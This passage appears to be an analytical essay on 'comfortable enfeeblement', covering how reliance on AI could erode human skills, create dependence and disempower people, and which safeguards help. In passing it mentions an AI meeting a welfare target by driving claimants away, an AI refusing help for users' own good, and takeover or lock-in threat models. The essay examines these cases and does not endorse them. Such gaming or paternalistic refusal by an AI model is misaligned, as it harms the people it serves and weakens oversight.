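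Ceasing to care about anything would be worse than losing any particular skill. A person who can no longer do useful work might take up chess, but not if nothing matters to them. This loss would also explain why it is troubling when people come to want less. Wanting fewer things can be wise, and many religions recommend it, but few people would want their children to be indifferent to everything.

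However, Rousse offers a philosophical account and a proposal for designing AI, and doesn't measure whether AI makes people care less. Caring may be much harder to lose than other skills. Toddlers care intensely about people and things before they can do much, and people with dementia often still love their families after they have forgotten how to cook or drive. AI could also give people more time for whatever they care about. Rousse himself points out that caring isn't always good, since drug cartels care about their business too.

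### Would games be enough?

People who didn't need skills could still develop them for their own sake. *The Grasshopper* (Suits, 2014), a philosophical dialogue first published in 1978, defines playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In golf, for example, the aim is to get a ball into a hole, but the rules forbid carrying it there, which would be the easiest way. Players accept the rules because they want to play golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would use the machine if he could.

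Suits thought that people in a utopia where machines supplied everything they needed would spend their time playing games, and that this would be the best life of all. He counted many activities as games, including carpentry. One of his characters could have a house just by wishing for it, but builds houses by hand because that takes more skill.

Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, disagree about what makes games worth playing. Hurka thinks good games are worth playing mainly because they are difficult, and doing difficult things is valuable in itself. He illustrates this with a simple scoring system in which each goal that people reach by their own efforts counts for one unit, plus one for every smaller goal they reached as a means to it. A carpenter who finishes a house in two stages, with two steps in each, scores 17 units. Seven unconnected tasks score only 7, and someone who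 asks a machine for a house scores 1 at most.

On Hurka's view, surgery and chess are equally valuable as achievements if they are equally complex. If he is right, a humanity that spent its days on difficult games might lose little of the value of achievement, and it would still be skilled. Tasioulas thinks the main value of games lies in play rather than achievement. If so, easy games might be nearly as valuable, and losing skill would matter less.

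Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues that people should welcome this kind of life. He thinks the way work is organized makes it bad for people, and that technology is making it worse. This is plausible for many jobs. Gallup's *State of the Global Workplace* (2025) classed only 21% of the world's employees as engaged in their work. Hurka's scoring also gives little value to repeating the same step, which many people are paid to do.

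According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that nobody knows what the games in Suits's utopia would be, so it isn't clear what people are supposed to look forward to. Suits described the games only vaguely, but chess, climbing and music already absorb some people for a lifetime, and people could start with those.

A more serious limitation of games is that nobody needs the result. People can choose to do something difficult, but that choice alone doesn't make them useful. Suppose one crew rows a lifeboat out to a wreck, and another races the same boat over the same course. Both crews need the same strength and skill, but only the first saves anyone. If drones could reach wrecks faster, the first crew could keep rowing for sport, but people would drown if it insisted on carrying out the rescues.

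Suits recognized this problem. At the end of the book, his Grasshopper has a vision of people who decide that a life of only games isn't worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, ban the machines, and come to believe their carpentry is necessary again.

It isn't always good to be needed. Nurses are useful because people fall ill, and no one would spread a disease to give nurses a purpose. People might also still need one another in ways that AI couldn't satisfy. A bride might want to hear her brother's wedding speech even if AI could write a better one.

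In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world where technology has removed the practical reasons even for many leisure activities. People would not need to exercise, for example, if a pill kept them fit. He suggests that they could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they do for their own sake, purposes they invent, and purposes that come from their ties to other people and to traditions. He is fairly optimistic about such a life, although it would lack some of the purposes that come from practical need.

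### Would people keep choosing difficulty?

Games can replace useful work only for people who play them, and the flourishing argument is about nearly everyone. More than 50,000 people finish the New York City Marathon in a typical year, even though they have faster ways to travel, but they are a small and unusually keen minority.

One reason for doubt comes from Suits himself, who wrote that outside games, people regard adding unnecessary obstacles as "a decidedly irrational thing to do" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). A teenager who wants a song will probably ask AI for one unless she already thinks of songwriting as something to do for its own sake. Learning an instrument also takes years, and the first few are often not much fun. Most people in Liu and colleagues' experiment preferred answers to hints, but this is weak evidence about hobbies because the task was fraction problems, which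 few people would do for fun.

The evidence about people with a lot of free time is mixed. In the 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them. However, the villagers were poor and anxious, unlike people in a comfortable future.

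Lottery winners are closer to that future. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners in Sweden cut back their paid work only modestly. But most of them already had skills, habits and colleagues, which someone who had never worked would lack. Adults who know what it is like to be good at something may well keep choosing to do difficult things, but their great-grandchildren are much less certain to do so.

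To be a catastrophe, the loss would also have to include almost everyone and continue indefinitely. About 400,000 Amish in North America already limit the technology they use, and their numbers roughly double every twenty years. A benevolent AI would presumably leave such communities alone, and they could show everyone else what a more demanding life was like. The AI could also teach anyone who asked, so relearning would be far easier than in a society whose last experts had died. The loss would be permanent only if generation after generation could change and chose not to.

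### A worse future or an existential catastrophe?

Even a permanent loss might be too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that pleasure, friendship, knowledge, achievement and self-direction each contribute equally to a good life. If everyone lost achievement and self-direction, the future would be worth 40% less. That would be a terrible waste, but it is below both of the thresholds that Greaves suggests for an existential catastrophe, 50% and 90%. If people also stopped learning about the world, the loss would be 60%, which passes the lower threshold. If they also stopped caring about one another, as Rousse fears, it would be 80%.

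The equal weights are invented, and different ones would give different answers. A hedonist would put all the weight on pleasure and find no loss. Krook seems to put nearly all the weight on self-direction.

A supporter of comfortable enfeeblement could reply that people would gain a great deal in exchange. They might live longer, see more of their friends and never have to do a boring or dangerous job. UNICEF estimated in 2016 that women and girls spend 200 million hours a day fetching water. Carrying a full can on one's head for miles takes skill, but hardly anyone would want to preserve the practice for that reason. If losing three of the five goods made each of the other two 50% more valuable, the total loss would fall from 60% to 40%.

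This reply is strong against the claim that enfeebled people would be worse off than people are today. Many would be far better off, especially compared with people who are now poor, ill or overworked. The reply is weaker against the claim of existential catastrophe, because whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe depends on how good the future could otherwise have been. People who kept their skills could also have AI that cured diseases and carried water, so the only gains that count are those people could get only by giving up their skills. These would include safer surgery, because no human surgeon would ever operate, and not having to struggle through years of training.

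Even if an enfeebled humanity were the happiest in history, it could have lost most of what it might have had, or only a little. That depends on how much of a good life comes from agency and how far games, friendship and chosen projects could replace that agency. Philosophers are far from agreeing on either question.

### Making people try

The puzzle in Krook's scenario is that an AI that acted in people's best interests wouldn't let them lose their autonomy if losing it is a harm that nothing can make up for. It would probably withhold some help, as Russell suggested. Comfortable enfeeblement is more likely with an AI that reliably gives people what they ask for. Rousse calls this catering and thinks most current AI systems do it.

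But an AI that refused to help adults for their own good would be paternalistic. It would also undermine the control over their own lives that it was meant to protect, because the AI would be deciding when they had to struggle. Some of the harm would fall on others. If AI stood back so that surgeons could practise, patients who had never agreed to this would die.

Someone can believe that skill is good for everyone and that an idle life is wasted, yet still defend other people's right to live idly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of what makes life go well doesn't by itself justify interfering in anyone's life.

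Children are different, because adults already make them learn to read and do arithmetic before they are old enough to see the point. Someone who has learned to do a few difficult things can make a better-informed choice about whether to continue, unlike the orphan in the monastery. Requiring children to learn such things would be a mild form of compulsion that most societies already accept.

Adults could also ask their AI to withhold some help. A person learning Italian, for example, might tell it not to translate a sentence until she had tried it herself. This avoids paternalism because she sets the rule. But it helps only people who still want to be good at something, since people who have lost that desire would have no reason to ask.

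## Which combinations are enough for a catastrophe, and which safeguards break them?

Skill loss, dependence and disempowerment can each be present or absent, which gives eight kinds of society. None guarantees a catastrophe. The table shows an example of each, the arguments that apply, and what else would have to be true for a catastrophe to happen.

| Conditions present | Example | Arguments that apply, and what else each one needs |
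|---|---|---|
| None | People use AI much as accountants use spreadsheets, and could manage without it. | No argument from enfeeblement applies, though an overwhelmingly strong AI could still take over. |
| Skill loss | AI does nearly all the work. Several unrelated systems can replace one another, and citizens vote on what they do. | Flourishing, if nothing makes up for the lost skills. Lock-in and takeover, if people can no longer judge or supervise AI. |
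| Dependence | Skilled engineers look after a power grid that only AI can balance fast enough. | Fragility, if the AI fails for months and the survivors cannot rebuild. Lock-in, if the AI does great harm but replacing it always costs too much. Takeover, if a contender controls the grid. |
| Disempowerment | Capable citizens grow their own food under a dictator with an AI army. | Lock-in, if the regime is terrible and never falls. Flourishing, if losing self-direction is a large enough loss by itself. |
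| Skill loss and dependence | Citizens of a democracy vote on everything, but only AI can run the farms and hospitals. | Fragility, if the AI fails for months with no backup and no recovery. The other three, on the conditions given above. |
| Skill loss and disempowerment | Villagers feed themselves, but AI has run the courts, taxes and schools for so long that nobody else could. | Lock-in, if the AI governs very badly and keeps working. Flourishing, if village life doesn't make up for the loss. |
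| Dependence and disempowerment | A desert city is full of good engineers, but its ruler's AI controls all the water. | Lock-in, if the ruler can always cut off rebels' water. Fragility, if the AI fails, the engineers can't restart the pumps in time and nobody rebuilds. |
| All three | Forster's underground people cannot repair the Machine, live without it or decide how it runs. | All four, each with its own further premises. |

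### Which skills, and whose power

Skill loss on its own supports little more than the flourishing argument if people forget how to cook, drive and operate on patients but can still judge what AI does for them. If they lose that judgement too, their votes may not protect them. Voters who can't tell a good hospital plan from a bad one still decide which plan wins, but they have little control over how many patients die. Of the three capacities that Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt describe, these voters may still have implementation and coordination, but they lack reasoning. The lock-in argument can therefore apply to people who still hold all their formal power. A contender could also benefit if the few people who supervise AI lost their skills, even if everyone else stayed capable.

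People who can't judge their options arguably aren't deciding anything, and so could count as disempowered too. This is partly a question of definition, but losing judgement and losing power need different remedies. Voters who have lost their judgement need education and honest advice, and they can vote to pay for both. The dictator's capable citizens already have the education and instead need political power.

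Dependence can cause a collapse without any skill loss. The engineers in the grid example understand their work, but no human could ever have balanced that grid by hand. If the AI failed for months, a great many people might die. But some survivors could build a simpler grid, so this would probably be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. Permanent collapse is more plausible if the survivors have lost their skills too. Democracy offers little protection here because voting can't restore the electricity supply.

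Capable people can also permanently lose political influence if their government no longer needs them, and preserving their skills would not prevent that.

The takeover argument is about how people lose power, so it mostly concerns societies where people still have some. But people who have drifted into disempowerment might still have a chance of regaining control, and a successful takeover could end that chance.

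Rousse quotes Russell's description of enfeebled people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Passengers on an ordinary cruise can't run the ship, depend on it to survive and have no say over its route. All three conditions hold for a week or two, and nearly everyone gets home safely. The cruise would be a catastrophe only if the ship sank without enough lifeboats, sailed somewhere terrible and never docked, or was seized by hijackers, or if spending a whole life as a passenger were a terrible waste.

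### When the AI fails and when it keeps working

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) distinguishes risks in which AI fails at something people want from risks in which it succeeds at something they don't want. Fragility is a risk of the first kind, and lock-in is mostly of the second, as with the welfare system that met its target by driving claimants away. Chin recommends making AI more trustworthy for the first kind and testing its capabilities for the second. Both are sensible, but neither would show whether people could still run a hospital without AI.

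The same society can be at risk of both collapse, if its AI stops, and lock-in, if the AI keeps it on a bad course. The same AI can't cause both at once, but over a century either could happen, or one could follow the other. A failure might even free the villagers in the table, who could feed themselves while they learned to govern, but it would kill Forster's underground people. Fear of collapse can also cause lock-in, because people who couldn't survive without an AI won't dare to switch it off.

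This overlap matters when estimating the total risk. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them, people keep their skills and fallbacks and avoid both dangers. In the other 50, they become enfeebled and dependent. In 20 of those 50, the AI eventually fails and civilization never recovers. In 30 of the 50, society gets stuck on a disastrous course. Twelve futures belong to both groups, because society gets stuck first and its AI fails later.

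Adding 20 and 30 gives 50 futures in which humanity loses its potential, but the correct total is 38, because 12 futures involve both dangers and are counted twice. Treating the two dangers as independent chances of 20% and 30% gives 44%, which is also too high, because enfeeblement contributes to both and they therefore tend to occur in the same futures. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid double counting by adding the futures lost with a catastrophe to those lost without one, here 20 plus 18.

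The overlap also affects how many futures a safeguard would save. Preventing every AI failure would save only 8 of the 20 futures in which AI fails, because the other 12 would still be stuck on a bad course. Preventing enfeeblement would save all 38 futures.

### The trouble with reliable AI

Making AI more reliable is the most obvious protection against collapse, but it also gives people less practice at managing without AI. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization that uses an automated checker to find errors in its work and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff good at finding them. The managers in the model expect skills to fade and bear all the losses from errors.

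Gan and Gan simulated this with three checkers of different quality. With the weakest, the organization catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works, and its staff catch 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the best, those figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. People with no special training would catch about 13%.

The managers have good reasons for their choice. Over a long period that includes interruptions, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. Its staff also start retraining as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods they catch 71.5% of errors. The managers' choice would be excellent for most work, but bad if a single missed error early in the interruption could destroy a city.

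*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a simple formula for a related problem, which it calls the reliability paradox. To keep their skill steady, people have to work on at least this share of cases:

h = γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is how often the AI fails, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. Suppose that φ is 1 and γ is 0.1. If the AI fails in 20% of cases, people have to work on a third of all cases. If it fails in 1%, they have to work on 91%, which would remove most of the point of having the AI.

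The formula gives such an extreme answer because it assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. *The Institutional Window* considers another version, in which they also learn from checking its correct answers. If checking taught them half as much, the paradox would almost disappear, because they would need to work on about 17% of cases with the AI that fails 1% of the time and about 14% with the one that fails 20% of the time.

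People may learn little from checking an AI's answers if they just accept them. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced radiologists' correct ratings of mammograms fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. This is evidence that they deferred to it, not that they had lost any skill. Still, someone who defers that much probably gets little practice.

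In the example of 100 futures, greater reliability could make matters slightly worse. Suppose a perfectly reliable AI prevented every collapse, but people practised so much less that they became enfeebled in 65 futures instead of 50. If 60% of those 65 futures still ended in lock-in, humanity would lose its potential in 39 futures instead of 38. These numbers are invented. If reliability reduced practice by less, it would be well worth having.

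### Paying for practice

People can practice regularly without AI even when the AI is reliable. Gan and Gan describe how American regulators already require practice in two professions. To keep active status, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

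Such rules are meant to preserve a fallback by keeping people able to do the work themselves. They can also help guard against lock-in and takeover if people practise judging and supervising AI. But the amount of practice can be a misleading measure, because pilots can satisfy the takeoff rule and still get little practice at the thinking that automation does for them. The best minimum would be a test of what people can do unaided, since the 20% practice rule that Park and colleagues simulated left people with less than half their initial skill.

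Practice might cost little compared with what AI saves. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of keeping staff able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. This requirement adds about 15% to the organization's costs with the best of the three checkers and nothing with the other two. Even with the extra 15%, the best checker costs less than half as much overall as the weakest.

A promise to retrain people after a failure isn't enough. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, an organization has to begin with 37% more skill than it needs. Otherwise its staff will fall below the required level before the training takes effect.

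Companies may not keep their staff skilled enough voluntarily, because other people suffer much of the harm from a failure. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the middle checker, staff catch 50% of errors at the start of an interruption if their employer bears all the harm, but only 23% if it bears 30%. Another reason is that workers can take their skills to a rival. *Managing the Human Fallback* finds that competition for workers can partly offset this, since people prefer jobs that teach them something. But employers may then offer more practice to workers who are already skilled, and less to those who most need it.

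That paper lists practical methods, such as making people handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, or commit to a judgement before consulting it. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

A country wouldn't need everyone to practise their skills to survive an AI failure. A reserve of trained engineers, farmers and nurses might be enough, much as a small fire service protects a large town. A reserve would do almost nothing to answer the flourishing argument, because everyone outside it could still lose their skills. It could also create a new danger, because if a few thousand engineers were the only people who could run the grid without AI, they could refuse to run it until the country met their demands.

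### Replacing the experts

Practice preserves the skills of today's experts, but they will eventually retire. Apprenticeships undermine the premise that people can't relearn, because they pass the skills on to people who can later teach others.

Protecting junior jobs may not be enough, because it also matters who trains the juniors. In Ide's model, novices are willing to pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future earnings. Instead, they work for very low wages in exchange for training, and automation makes that labour worth less. One possible remedy is for governments to pay leading experts to train people, much as many countries subsidize teaching hospitals.

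Mandatory training also helps. In professions that require it, AI would erode collective knowledge but not eliminate it, according to the Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026).

The limit on AI accuracy that Acemoglu and colleagues propose is harder to accept. It would preserve people's reasons to learn, but doctors using an AI limited this way would give some patients worse advice today. Those patients might reasonably object to suffering for the sake of medical knowledge decades from now. A country that imposed the limit alone could also fall behind its rivals.

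Sharing knowledge more widely avoids this conflict. In the same model, better ways of pooling what people discover, such as public forums and professional networks, always make people better off and reduce the risk of collapse. But it matters how people pool it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing specialized local AI systems with a single global one worsens people's learning in at least one respect. Using a variety of AI systems could therefore help preserve knowledge as well as keep services running.

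### Backups don't replace judgement

A backup AI can end dependence without restoring any skills, which would move a society from "skill loss and dependence" to "skill loss" in the table. The danger of collapse would fall, but people would be no better at noticing when the main AI and the backup were both following a bad course. They might get worse at it, because an organization with a good backup has less reason to pay for practice.

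A backup can also share the original's mistakes. In Gan and Gan's example, a human reviewer and a second AI both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

Backups can also conflict with attempts to regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra copies of an AI can keep essential services running during a shutdown, but make a harmful process harder to stop if they take part in it. A government would want backups that start automatically when an AI breaks down, but not when officials have switched it off because it is dangerous. One solution is to use a different kind of system as the backup, with its own off switch and staff.

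Manual fallback avoids this problem, but people can't do nearly as much work as the AI did, so they may have to lower their standards in a planned way. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the staff who caught 21.5% of errors could catch 50.6% if they accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%. A hospital might send more patients for a second opinion while its AI was down. This would be slow and expensive but would allow time for retraining.

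### Keeping power and learning to use it

Elections, independent courts and human control of the armed forces make it harder for a contender to seize power and easier for people to change a bad course. But they are nearly useless in a long power cut, and they can't make an idle life worthwhile.

They also slow the AI down. If officials have to approve every decision, rivals might overtake the country. If officials approve everything without reading it, the safeguard provides no protection. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that reviewers need enough information, competence and time, and must be able to refuse in practice. Even then, reviewers with poor judgement could reject good advice. Requiring human approval only for decisions that would be hard to reverse would ease the conflict between speed and careful review, provided that people could recognize those decisions.

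AI that teaches could help to supply the competence, provided that it isn't the same AI its students will have to check.

AI could also resolve much of the conflict between reliability and practice. Gan and Gan suggest testing staff by planting known errors in work that someone has already verified. Airport X-ray machines similarly add images of fake weapons to real bags, which keeps screeners alert even though real weapons are rare. An AI could plant errors like these every day in medicine, engineering or government, so people would get regular practice even if their systems hardly ever failed. They would still need to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

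A society that can't put every safeguard in place should probably first protect people's power to govern themselves. Citizens who have that power can decide to pay for teachers to restore lost skills, while skilled people without it may never get to use what they know. The exception is a society that couldn't survive a few months without its AI, which needs a working fallback more urgently because even a well-run democracy can't train enough farmers before the food runs out.
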